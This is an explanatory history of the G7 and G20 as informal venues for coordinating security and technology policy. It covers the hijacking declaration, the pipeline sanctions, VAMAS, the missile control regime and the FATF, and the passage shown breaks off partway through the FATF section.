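# The G7 and G20 as venues for coordinating technology and security, 1975 to 2026

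## How the G7 and the G20 work

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal groups of governments whose leaders meet, usually once a year, to agree on common policies. The G7 brings together seven rich democracies. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Neither group has a treaty, a permanent staff or any power to compel its members. Both began with economic policy, but governments have since used them for issues as varied as aircraft hijacking, money laundering, export controls and artificial intelligence (AI). The effect of a promise made in either group depends a good deal on who writes it and who has to carry it out.

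### Members and origins

The G7 grew out of the economic crisis after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when oil prices soared and the rich economies went into recession together. The leaders of France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States met at the Château de Rambouillet, near Paris, from 15 to 17 November 1975. The G7's *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975) reported an exchange of views on the world economy, and Garavoglia (1994) credits the meeting with an important agreement on exchange rates. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). Russia's membership made the group a G8 from 1998 to 2014. The European Union (EU) attends every summit but does not count as one of the seven and never holds the chair, according to Malay Mail (2026). Garavoglia writes that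 the leaders dealt almost only with economics until 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then put security on the agenda at Venice in 1980.

The G20 came out of a different crisis, the financial panic that spread from Thailand across Asia and on to Russia and Brazil between 1997 and 1999. The G7 had no regular forum for dealing with the governments of the affected countries. In June 1999 its leaders promised to set up an informal mechanism for dialogue with "systemically important countries", according to the G20 Research Group's *New G20 Forum* (2000). G7 finance ministers announced the new group that September, and the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors first met in Berlin in December. Their *Communiqué* (1999) gave the group's purpose as co-operation for stable and sustainable growth. G20 leaders first met in November 2008, during the global financial crisis.

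Accounts differ on how the G20's founders chose its members. According to eNCA's *G7, G20 and beyond*, two senior officials, Caio Koch-Weser of Germany and Timothy Geithner of the United States, went through the candidates by economic weight and region. Dobson, in *The G20 and its position within global governance*, describes "back-of-the-envelope" calculations by the Canadian finance minister, Paul Martin, and the US Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, with no clear criteria. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can consider economic weight and region without publishing a rule. Without a rule, a country outside the group cannot claim to have met the threshold for membership. The number of countries listed also changed, from eighteen in the G7 Research Group's *Finance Minister Paul Martin Chosen as Inaugural Chairperson* (1999) to nineteen in the backgrounder of early 2000.

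| | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU takes part | The same seven, plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey; the EU; since 2023 the African Union |
| First meeting | Leaders of six countries, 1975 | Finance ministers and central bank governors, 1999; leaders, 2008 |
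| Original problem | Oil shock, recession, unstable exchange rates | Financial crises in emerging economies |
| Chair in 2025, 2026, 2027 | Canada, France, United States | South Africa, United States, United Kingdom |

### The chair, the sherpas and consensus

Each year one member holds the presidency and chairs the group, sets the agenda, hosts and pays for the meetings, and sends the invitations. The French Foreign Ministry describes the G7 as having "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The G20 maintains continuity between presidencies through a "troika", in which the previous, current and next chairs work together. Its leaders made the troika permanent at Cannes in 2011 but turned down a British proposal for a small secretariat, according to Hagebölling's *Concert Governance* (2021).

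A new chair can change the working groups and the guest list. ORF America's *The United States' New G20 Priorities* counts 21 G20 working groups before the American presidency of 2026, eight on finance and thirteen on everything else. LatestLY's *US Holds First G20 Sherpa Meeting Without South Africa* reported that the Trump administration replaced the thirteen with four, one for each of its three themes (deregulation, energy and new technology) and one for trade. The United States invited only Poland as a full guest for 2026, according to the South Asian Herald. France, chairing the G7 in the same year, invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, and included them in the preparatory talks from January. The members decide the content of a text, and guests may add their names to it.

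Sherpas, the officials who negotiate a summit's texts on their leaders' behalf, do most of the drafting. They are named after the guides who take climbers up mountains. In France the president's diplomatic adviser usually does the job for both groups. Sherpas take in proposals from ministers and specialist working groups, bargain over the wording, and leave the leaders only the points they could not settle themselves. In the G20 the finance ministers' deputies do the same work on a separate finance track. Hagebölling counted about a dozen G20 preparatory meetings a year just after the financial crisis, 65 under Russia's presidency in 2013 and 114 under Germany's in 2017, when there were 18 working groups and task forces.

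A communiqué is the agreed text that a summit or ministerial meeting publishes. It binds governments politically but not legally. A specific promise of future action in it counts as a commitment. The title of the text makes no legal difference, although in 1975 the French pressed for "declaration" because they felt it implied more commitment to act, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Rambouillet G7 Communique* (1975).

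Neither group votes. A text passes by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects when the chair puts it forward. If members cannot reach consensus, the chair can issue a statement in its own name, setting out what they agreed on and what they did not. The G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 came close to this outcome. The United States stayed away, and Argentina was expected to reject the declaration. According to ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20*, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa therefore put the text to the leaders at the start of the summit instead of the end, and Argentina rejected it only after they had adopted it without objection. This secured the declaration, but not American support for carrying it out. The need for consensus also makes it hard to expel a member. In 2022 Western governments could not expel Russia from the G20 because others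 opposed it, though in 2026 the United States, as chair, left South Africa out.

### One promise, from speech to summit

France promised to reduce global imbalances as the main project of its 2026 G7 presidency. These are the lasting gaps between countries that sell far more abroad than they buy, above all China, and countries that do the reverse, chiefly the United States. According to Kirton (2026), in *Promising but Precarious Prospects for the G7's Evian Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron raised the idea at the United Nations in September 2025, more than three months before France took the chair. By mid-December, French officials had turned it into a work plan with a shared diagnosis, shared definitions, remedies and some means of follow-up. The sherpas met at Versailles from 20 to 22 January 2026, and afterwards the presidency published eight priorities with imbalances at the top. Kirton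 takes the timing as a sign that every member, including the United States, had agreed.

The finance ministers took up the subject by videoconference on 27 January. Experts reported in the spring. Officials from Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the background work for the finance ministers, and the French Treasury described their participation as a first. On 11 June France convened a video meeting of the G7, its partner countries and China. The leaders then met at Evian and adopted a statement on balanced growth, one of nine texts that all seven approved. Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* that China has to deal with overcapacity, subsidies and weak consumption, Europe has to invest more, and the United States has to address its trade and budget deficits.

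The leaders could follow up on the promise in two ways, and one was through existing institutions. They recognised a role for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which already assesses its members' external balances, and asked their ministers to prepare work on food and fertilisers for September. The IMF can publish a finding that a country saves or borrows too much, but a government that does not need IMF loans can treat the finding as advice.

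The other way depended on national politics, where the obstacles were clear before the summit began. Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official whom Kirton quotes, expected only "rhetoric on global imbalances", because no American president can make credible promises about the budget without Congress. China, whose surplus was the largest part of the problem, had taken part in a video call but was not a party to the text.

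Another Evian text, a call for a safer digital space for minors, was much closer to legislation, partly because some of the laws already existed. Macron noted that several governments had completed laws to protect children online, and he praised Australia, which is not in the G7 and was not at Evian, as the pioneer. A summit may spread such a policy or give hesitant governments political cover, but these laws did not originate at one.

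### Why governments choose informal clubs

Political scientists call bodies of this type informal intergovernmental organisations. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define them as high-level associations of three or more states that share explicit expectations without a treaty and meet repeatedly without a secretariat. They identified 149 founded since 1815. About 32% deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal organisations, which is surprising if you assume governments want firm legal commitments where the stakes are highest.

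Their explanation is that security is also where governments least like to give up control. An informal body lets them co-operate without handing authority to an international staff, and talk frankly without recorded votes or a written record. Because there is no treaty for parliaments to ratify, leaders can agree on a response quickly during a crisis and revise it a year later. Informal bodies are also smaller, with an average of 24 members compared with 37 for formal ones, so fewer governments can block a consensus. Governments are also more willing to join a body that they can easily leave. Manulak and Snidal (2020), in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, show that new means of communication made it cheaper to run a group without a headquarters.

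Informal bodies can last. The leaders at Rambouillet intended a single meeting, but the summits continued. Only 13% of the 149 informal bodies have ended without a replacement, compared with 34% of formal organisations, though Vabulas and Snidal caution that the informal ones are younger and have had less time to fail.

Governments that work through informal groups such as the G7 and G20 give up much of what makes a promise believable. A communiqué does not bind the next government, no neutral staff checks who has acted, and national ministries have to handle the paperwork. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, write that governments can easily opt out of non-binding agreements, which limits how far such groups can produce authoritative rules. They also doubt that convenience explains the whole trend toward informal groups, arguing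 that powerful states see binding rules as concessions to weaker ones and prefer arrangements that leave them free to act. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, infers that many of these bodies may be poorly suited to the problems they face.

The membership data offer some support for both sides. The G8 countries have the most memberships, between 47 and 59 each, as one would expect if informality suits powerful states. But governments of every size and region now create informal bodies, and they would hardly do so if these served only great powers.

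### Governing through other bodies

The G7 and the G20 have no staff, but they can get detailed work done through other organisations. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), edited by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, calls this orchestration, in which one body enlists an intermediary, which it supports and steers but does not command, to influence a third party. For the G7 and the G20, the intermediary is a delegated body, an organisation that leaders create or instruct to write and monitor rules. Examples are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and standard-setting organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulation.

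In the usual sequence, leaders state an aim and name a body to pursue it. The body's experts write standards, which are soft law, meaning that states or firms are expected to follow them but no court enforces them. National regulators or parliaments then turn the standards into domestic rules. The body may also organise peer review afterwards, in which experts from other members assess a country's laws and practice and publish their findings. A delegated body provides some of the institutional memory and follow-up that a rotating chair lacks, and it keeps working after the leaders have moved to other subjects.

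Hagebölling describes delegation as a trade-off between competence and control. A body with expert, independent staff writes better rules but is harder for governments to steer. He argues that the G7 and the G20 manage this trade-off by combining universal organisations such as the IMF with smaller, club-like bodies they can direct more closely. The choice of intermediary can itself cause disagreement. When the G20 took up excess steel capacity, a source of tension between the United States and China, it turned to the OECD for technical support. The OECD had the expertise, but some G20 members saw it as a Western organisation.

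### Legitimacy and results

In 2010 Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the G20 "a self-appointed group" in a *Der Spiegel* interview that Hagebölling quotes. His complaint concerned input legitimacy, the acceptance a body earns by giving the people it affects a say. Defenders of the clubs mostly appeal to output legitimacy, the acceptance a body earns by solving problems. They can point out that G20 leaders govern about 80% of the world economy, according to *Untapped potential*, an article on the group's role in global governance. They can also point out that a few large economies can often settle what a meeting of nearly 200 states cannot.

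The two kinds of legitimacy are harder to separate in practice. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) observe in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* that members could see the G8 as a useful place to prepare for IMF meetings, while countries outside it saw great powers settling matters beforehand and presenting everyone else with the result. Outsiders who feel that way have less reason to apply the rules, and rules that only members apply may not solve the problem. France faced this difficulty over imbalances, so it wanted China on the call.

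Claims that a summit succeeded often run together four levels of result, which need different evidence.

1. *Words agreed.* Members adopt a common text. The communiqué itself is the evidence. The Evian statement on balanced growth reached this level on the day the leaders adopted it.
2. *A body created.* Leaders set up an organisation, or give an existing one a new task, and it has the people, money and mandate to do the work. Naming the IMF in a statement is a weak form of this; a new monitoring programme with its own staff would be a strong one.
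3. *National rules changed.* Governments alter laws, regulations or budgets. For imbalances, that might be an American budget law that cuts the deficit. Timing matters here, because a law that was already on its way, like some of those on child safety online, owes little to the summit. Compliance scores, in which researchers rate whether members acted on a commitment, help only in part, since a government can earn credit for steps well short of a new law.
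4. *Behaviour changed.* Firms, officials or states act differently, and would not have done so otherwise. Chinese households would spend more and the trade gap would narrow, for reasons that one could trace to the agreement and not to a recession or a shift in exchange rates.

A result at one level does not guarantee a result at the next. Governments can pass laws that nobody enforces, and firms sometimes change their practices in response to a communiqué alone because they expect a law to follow.

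## Hijacking, a gas pipeline and missile technology, 1975 to 1987

The G7 leaders made their first notable security promise, on aircraft hijacking, at an economic summit in Bonn in July 1978. Blumenau (2016), in *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism*, found no mention of terrorism in the West German or American papers prepared for the meeting. Japanese prime minister Takeo Fukuda proposed a statement, Pierre Trudeau of Canada took up the idea, and the leaders discussed the wording over lunch on the last day.

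The summits could move easily from exchange rates to hijackings because the participants were heads of government, who did not need anyone's permission to change the subject. The founders, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France and Helmut Schmidt of West Germany, had wanted leaders to attend because a minister could deal only with the business of one department.

They also had recent cases in mind. In October 1977 Palestinian hijackers allied with the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, forced a Lufthansa airliner to fly to Mogadishu, where West German commandos stormed it. A few weeks earlier Japan had given in to the Japanese Red Army to free the passengers of another aircraft, and other governments had criticised it for encouraging more attacks. Blumenau suggests that Fukuda saw an easy way to repair Japan's reputation.

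### The Bonn declaration on hijacking

The Hague Convention of 1970 already required a state that found a hijacker on its territory to extradite him or submit his case for prosecution, as the British minister Douglas Hurd told Parliament (Hansard, 1981). But the convention set no penalty for a state that did neither. Britain and Switzerland proposed one at a conference in Rome in 1973, but their proposal failed because opponents held that only the UN Security Council could authorise collective sanctions.

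The seven leaders set their own penalty for any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or did not return the aircraft. Under the G7's *Statement on Air-Hijacking, Bonn Summit* (1978), their governments would take "immediate action to cease all flights to that country". They would also begin to halt flights arriving from it, and flights by its airlines from anywhere else. The threat was serious on paper, since the seven countries accounted for about 70% of airline passengers in the non-communist world. The leaders hoped they would never have to carry it out.

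Officials then had to work out what their leaders had promised. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Questions Arising out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking* (1978), British diplomats asked what sort of thing "the Club" was, whether the ban covered airlines of third countries, and whether it applied to a government that only refuelled a hijacked plane. They also asked how to treat a country that prosecuted a hijacker "but gave him an absurdly small sentence".

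Experts from the seven met in August 1978 and agreed on contact points and a group that would consult during a hijacking, but they got little further. Air service agreements, the treaties under which two countries let each other's airlines land, did not generally allow one side to stop flights because of a hijacking. France insisted on renegotiating them first. The West German foreign ministry calculated that full implementation would mean changing 80 treaties, each with parliamentary approval, and would take at least eight years. France also feared that its airline would lose business to airlines from countries that had not joined.

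West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had predicted a "snowball effect" as other governments signed up. By May 1979 only fourteen had done so publicly, among them Australia, the Philippines and Iceland. The Netherlands and other small European countries had airlines whose participation would have made the threat much stronger, but they disliked being presented with a text they had played no part in drafting. West Germany and France had decided to keep them out of the talks on implementation too, reasoning that more participants would make agreement harder. They were probably right, but excluding these countries lost the declaration much of its support.

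The leaders continued to present the declaration as a success. In the G7's *Press Release on Airhijacking* (1979), issued in Tokyo, they said that enforcement measures had so far "not been necessary". President Jimmy Carter later wrote that private warnings under the declaration had made Libya stop helping hijackers at once. Blumenau found nothing in the three countries' archives to support this.

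The G7 leaders first made real use of the declaration in 1981. That March, hijackers held a Pakistani airliner for more than twelve days, shot a passenger and surrendered in Syria after Pakistan agreed to release 55 people, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Boeing 720-030B AP-AZP, Monday 2 March 1981*. The aircraft had stopped in Afghanistan on the way. At the Ottawa summit in July, the leaders accused Afghanistan's Soviet-backed government of giving the hijackers refuge, and proposed to suspend all flights to and from the country unless it immediately complied with its obligations (G7, 1981). Although they had promised immediate action in 1978, they were still giving Afghanistan a last chance to comply four months after the hijacking.

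The sanctions against Ariana Afghan Airlines did follow, and Levitt (1987), in *International Counterterrorism Cooperation*, calls them the most important single action that the seven took to implement their declarations on terrorism. They were also easy to impose, because Afghanistan accounted for a tiny part of Western airlines' traffic and few governments objected to punishing it after the Soviet invasion. During the hijacking, Paul Wilkinson, a British terrorism scholar, had told *Time* that the seven should cut air links with Syria if it sheltered the hijackers, but the Ottawa statement named only Afghanistan.

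The Bonn declaration had more effect later that year, after mercenaries who had failed to overthrow the government of the Seychelles escaped to South Africa in a hijacked plane. The Seychelles and the United States warned South Africa that it could face the Bonn sanctions, and it put the men on trial. Blumenau thinks the warning worked partly because it came before any official measure, which let South Africa give way without losing face. This is the clearest case of the declaration changing what a government did, although prosecuting a few mercenaries was a small demand.

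After that the declaration fell out of use. Serious hijackings involving G7 countries became rarer, and a UN convention on hostage-taking gave governments a firmer legal basis for prosecution. The members had also seen what a stronger version might commit them to, and when the United States suggested a similar approach to embassy seizures in 1980, West Germany, Italy and Japan reduced it to a political statement with no automatic response.

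### The pipeline and the Versailles summit

The next dispute was over a new pipeline from Siberia, worth about $10 billion according to Time's *A Deal in the Pipeline*. West European governments had agreed to buy Soviet gas through it, and their companies would supply much of the equipment. The Reagan administration wanted to stop or delay the project, partly because it feared that Western Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline.

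The leaders discussed economic relations with the Soviet Union at Versailles in June 1982. The Americans wanted to limit the subsidised loans that European governments used to help Moscow buy their goods. In the summit declaration, the leaders promised caution in financial relations with the Soviet bloc and commercial prudence in limiting export credits, but they set no ceiling, interest rate or deadline. The Americans could read this as a promise to cut lending, and the French as a description of their existing practice.

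The compromise lasted about two weeks. On 22 June the United States extended its ban to the foreign affiliates of American companies and to foreign companies using American patents and licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982). A European manufacturer could now break American law by shipping a turbine from its own factory, under a contract signed before the ban, because the design was American. Western governments used controls with a similar reach against Russia after 2022, but in 1982 the controls fell on American allies. The *Info Pack* notes that the wider ban added arguments about extraterritorial law and the sanctity of contracts to the original one about gas.

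The allies refused to comply, and several European firms went ahead with deliveries. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote* described key allies as in "open defiance" while the House of Representatives prepared to vote on overturning Reagan's policy. At a congressional hearing in September summarised in the Joint Economic Committee's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* (1982), the committee's chairman, Henry Reuss, said that the sanctions had no clear legal or trade-policy basis and the administration had set no criteria for lifting them.

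Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November. George Shultz, his new secretary of state, had negotiated an accord in which the allies agreed to avoid trade that contributed to the Soviet Union's "military or strategic advantage", but nobody defined that advantage. *A Change in Course* (1982), a comment piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, judged the accord "more rhetoric than anything else" and said it mainly served to make Reagan look as if he had got something in return. This seems about right. The pipeline went ahead, and the United States had meanwhile increased its own grain sales to the Soviet Union, as RFE/RL points out, which made it hard to ask Europeans to give up their contracts.

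The vague wording at Versailles was arguably the best available, since publishing no agreement would have made the split public. But it left the leaders without a shared rule, and the United States, which wanted tougher action, then tried to impose its own. Most of the cost would have fallen on European companies, and their governments would not accept that without having agreed to it, even from a close ally.

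### A working group that lasted

At the same summit, the leaders set up a working group on technology, growth and employment at France's suggestion. It led to 18 technical projects, according to *Versailles Materials Project Moves Toward Independence*. One was the Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS), which was meant to establish the scientific basis for standards on new materials (European Commission, *Signature on behalf of the European Communities of the memorandum of understanding*, 1984).

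A company selling an advanced ceramic has to tell its customers how strong the material is, but a laboratory in Tokyo may get a different figure from one in London. In VAMAS, laboratories in several countries test the same material, compare their results and work out why they differ. They can then propose a common method. Yoshihara (1999), in *International Standardization of Surface Analysis*, describes how this worked for two techniques that use electrons to identify the chemical elements on a surface. Laboratories jointly checked the accuracy of each technique and proposed standard procedures to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which adopted some of them after further discussion.

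The Versailles materials project, VAMAS, was modest in scale, costing about $2 million a year within four years of the summit. Its ceramics group carried out 12 projects and 12,000 experiments over 12 years, according to Quinn and Begley in *VAMAS Technical Working Area #3*. Membership grew beyond the G7 to 16 economies, including Australia, according to *Underpinning standards development for advanced materials*. In September 2025 the steering committee held its 50th meeting, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Nishijima (2026), who attended for Japan, writes in *50th VAMAS Steering Committee Meeting* that VAMAS is the only Versailles project still running.

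VAMAS had several advantages that the credit compromise lacked. Every participant gained from comparable measurements, and no government had to give up a valuable contract. National laboratories did the work, and they would have been testing materials anyway. The members signed memoranda of understanding that made the project self-sustaining, according to Freiman and Early in *VAMAS*, so it did not need a new decision from each summit. Its success should not all be credited to the leaders' choice of subject, because most of the working group's other 17 projects did not last.

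### Controlling missile technology

In November 1982, the month he lifted the pipeline sanctions, Reagan began a much more successful attempt to restrict exports together with the allies. The White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), a directive he signed on 30 November, replaced American guidance on missile exports from 1964. He also told officials to seek common controls with other supplier countries, according to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997).

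Washington had grown worried after South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched a space rocket in 1980. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists these events among the causes of the new policy. The developing countries' programmes relied on parts and know-how from a few industrial states, and a buyer could collect many of the parts one at a time as ordinary civilian goods. Refusing a sale would achieve little if another supplier took the order.

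The Americans approached Britain first, in late 1982 or early 1983. France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan soon joined the talks, which all seven governments kept secret. Ozga writes that the countries were included because they were major suppliers of missile technology, so the group had the same members as the G7 by coincidence. Officials did most of the work. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American policy on the subject, treats the talks as an example of what working-level experts can achieve when senior officials back them. He makes this point in his foreword to *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a history by Speier, one of the American negotiators.

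Agreement still took more than four years. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile, and the Americans needed about 18 months to persuade the others to control both. Such controls threatened several members' space industries and relations with developing countries. The seven reached a consensus in March 1985 and quietly began to apply the controls. According to Ozga, France then held up the announcement because it wanted American concessions over a treaty creating a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. The governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) by exchanging diplomatic notes on 16 April 1987.

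The Missile Technology Control Regime consists of guidelines and an annex listing goods that each member promises to control through its own laws. It is not a treaty, nor an organisation in the usual sense. The shared list was meant to stop any member from winning business by being less strict than the others, which the pipeline sanctions had failed to do.

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
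| What it covers | Complete missiles, space rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km; major parts such as rocket stages and guidance sets; the factories that make them | Other parts, materials and equipment, many with civilian uses, such as propellants and navigation instruments |
| How members treat an export | A "strong presumption" of refusal, and no transfers of factories at all | A decision case by case, with assurances about the final use |

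The 500 kg figure corresponds to the likely weight of a new nuclear state's first, rather crude warhead, and the 300 km figure to distances in compact regions of conflict, especially the Middle East.

Governments have to read the two limits together, because a missile can fly farther with a lighter payload. The annex, as reproduced in *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, therefore requires them to consider "the ability to trade off range and payload". Suppose a manufacturer advertises a missile that carries 800 kg for 280 km, just short of the Category I range. If the missile could reach 300 km with a 500 kg warhead, it still belongs in Category I.

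American officials claimed that China's M-11 missile, which had a stated range of 280 km, could carry more than 500 kg beyond 300 km if fitted with a smaller warhead. China's leaders denied that the missile exceeded the limits.

A firm that wants to sell a guidance set abroad applies to its own government for a licence. Officials check whether the annex lists the item, who is buying it and what it is for. They can refuse the licence and tell the other members, so that the buyer does not get the item from one of them instead. In the regime's first 29 months the United States refused 29 licences and the other members reported 13 refusals, according to Ozga. The rules therefore affected real sales, though these figures do not include firms that decided not to apply. No international body checks a government's decisions, and the MTCR has nothing like the peer reviews of the Financial Action Task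 Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering.

### New members and old suppliers

The original membership left out Sweden and Switzerland, whose companies had supplied missile projects, and the Soviet Union, the largest exporter of complete missiles. American officials said it was simpler to negotiate with allies first. Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected Moscow to be hostile, since it earned money and influence from missile sales.

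Membership grew quickly after the Cold War, reaching 25 by the end of 1993, and is now 35, according to NTI, a research organisation on nuclear and other threats. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa had all been targets of the regime's controls before they joined. From 1993 the United States let new members keep civilian space programmes if they gave up offensive long-range missiles, and offered easier access to space technology as an inducement. In the same year, the members extended the rules to missiles intended for chemical or biological weapons, whatever their range and payload.

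Wider membership closed some gaps but made compliance less certain. Russia had joined the regime by 1997, yet Bowen reported many recent cases of missile technology leaving the country. He could not tell whether the government was unwilling or unable to enforce its promises.

China stayed outside the regime. In 1988 it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km. The United States imposed sanctions in May 1991 over sales of M-11 technology to Pakistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Chronology*, and lifted them when China promised in writing in 1992 to observe the guidelines. But China did not accept the tighter guidelines of 1993. It had seen the regime from the start as rules that others had written against its interests. Carrying out its pledge also required a licensing system, because Chinese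 export companies could often sell without much control from Beijing.

### What the missile controls stopped

The best example in the regime's favor is Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, but American intelligence concluded in 1988 that it was meant to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

The Condor II case was embarrassing at first because companies in the regime's own member states had supplied much of the technology. American and British officials accused SNIA-BPD, an Italian company, of supplying the project in breach of the new rules. The United States blocked exports of American technology to the company until Italy dealt with the complaint, and in 1989 Italian authorities charged nine former employees. Members discussed Condor II at their first policy meeting in September 1988 and embargoed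 technology for it. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990.

Bowen credits the embargo and American diplomatic pressure for most of this, and their effects are hard to separate. The guidelines gave Washington a standard to hold Italy to, and without them a European supplier could have replied that it was doing nothing wrong. But it was an American threat that moved the Italian company. Argentina also had its own reasons to stop, since a commercial satellite launcher was unlikely to recover its costs, as American officials stressed.

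North Korea could make Scud missiles itself, and it sold them, along with the means to produce them, to Iran and Syria. American sanctions had little effect because North Korea was already under a broad embargo, had little trade to lose, and earned much of its income from these sales. It also imported few missile parts that the members could refuse to supply. Pikayev's *Global Control System* treats the North Korean and Iranian missile launches of 1998 as a dramatic demonstration that the existing rules were inadequate.

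That verdict is fair if the aim was to prevent all missile proliferation. Ozga had argued only that the regime could slow the spread of technology, not that it could stop a determined country. By that standard, the regime did quite well. Bowen found that by January 1993 North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles in violation of the guidelines. Restrictions on parts had also hurt Brazil's programmes. The controls worked best on countries that needed foreign components and cared about their relations with the suppliers.

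### Drones and the right to reinterpret

The regime's limits apply to drones as well as missiles, because both are unmanned and can carry a weapon, but they have never applied to piloted aircraft. When the seven announced the regime, an American official said there was "no feasible way" to control the world aircraft market as effectively, since it was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year. By the 2010s there was also a market for large drones, and the American Reaper fell into Category I.

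In March 2018, the United States proposed changing the treatment of slower drones. It adopted a similar policy on its own in July 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. It would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km per hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of refusal. President Joe Biden kept this policy. In January 2025, his outgoing administration also allowed more flexibility for some missiles, drones and space rockets going to partners with strong export controls, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

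The Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The State Department gave a commercial reason, "opening new markets" for American manufacturers, in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to Open New Markets, State Department Says* (2025).

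The change is defensible because a Reaper flies more like an aircraft than a ballistic missile, and a country that cannot buy one from the United States may buy a similar drone from China, which is not an MTCR member. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues for much more radical reform, on the view that American missiles and drones held by partners help to solve the security problem. The objection is that every supplier can find partners it trusts and a competitor it fears. In 1989 France defended a sale of rocket-engine technology to Brazil as permitted under the guidelines, and the United States protested that Brazil could use it for missiles. The United States has now claimed for its own exports the kind of latitude it opposed then. The other 34 members had no vote on the decision because each member licenses its own sales.

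## Money-laundering rules, from 1989

The G7 created its most influential delegated body at the Paris summit in July 1989. The leaders ended a list of eight measures against drugs with a promise to "convene a financial action task force", according to the text kept by the American Presidency Project. Its job was to study how to stop criminals from using banks to launder money, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income. For example, a cocaine dealer who owns a restaurant can deposit drug money in its account and declare it as income from meals the restaurant never sold.

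The leaders wanted a report by April 1990. They opened the work to other interested countries, and according to Hansard (1990), eight took part: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. With the seven and the European Commission, this made 16 founding members. The choice looks shrewd, because Switzerland and Luxembourg earned money from bank secrecy and would have gained customers if the rules had left them out. Some small European countries also helped write the rules, which they had not done for the hijacking declaration.

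The experts of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) divided into three groups, one on the methods and scale of laundering, one on law, and one on administrative and financial co-operation, according to NCJRS (1990), the American justice department's reference service. Their report, published on 19 April 1990, made forty recommendations. Governments then kept the FATF going, and later also made it responsible for countering the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, described it as a 65-person body based in Paris.

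### The standards and the reviews

The Forty Recommendations are soft law. They ask governments to make money laundering a crime and to have banks do much of the detecting. A bank has to identify its customer and, if the customer is a company, its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls it. The bank then watches the account and reports suspicious transactions to a national agency. The FATF revises the text as problems appear. In June 2026 it changed Recommendation 6, on sanctions against terrorists, so that the sanctions would not block humanitarian aid.

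Roughly once a decade, experts from other countries check how well each government has followed the FATF's recommendations. In this "mutual evaluation", they compare the country's laws with the recommendations, visit the country, and write a draft report, which its government can dispute before the full membership adopts a final version.

At first the reviewers looked mainly at laws. Since 2013 they have also rated results, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether courts confiscate their money, because police can ignore a good law for years after it passes. The latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts still more weight on results, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank. The FATF (2026) reported after its June meeting that each country now also receives a list of key actions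 to complete within three years.

Nine regional sister bodies extended the standards beyond the FATF's founders. Their members promise to apply the FATF's recommendations and undergo the same kind of review. Namibia belongs to the body for eastern and southern Africa, and Algeria to the one for the Middle East and North Africa. Together with the FATF's own members, they make up a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, including territories such as the British Virgin Islands as well as states. Most of these governments had no part in writing the original rules.

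### From the first blacklist to two lists

For its first decade the FATF relied on reviews and peer pressure, and its members explicitly rejected a blacklist. The G7 pushed it toward a tougher approach. In 1998 the G7 finance ministers complained that some countries and territories, including offshore financial centres, still offered "excessive banking secrecy" and let criminals hide behind shell companies. They asked the FATF to recommend a response by the 1999 Cologne summit.

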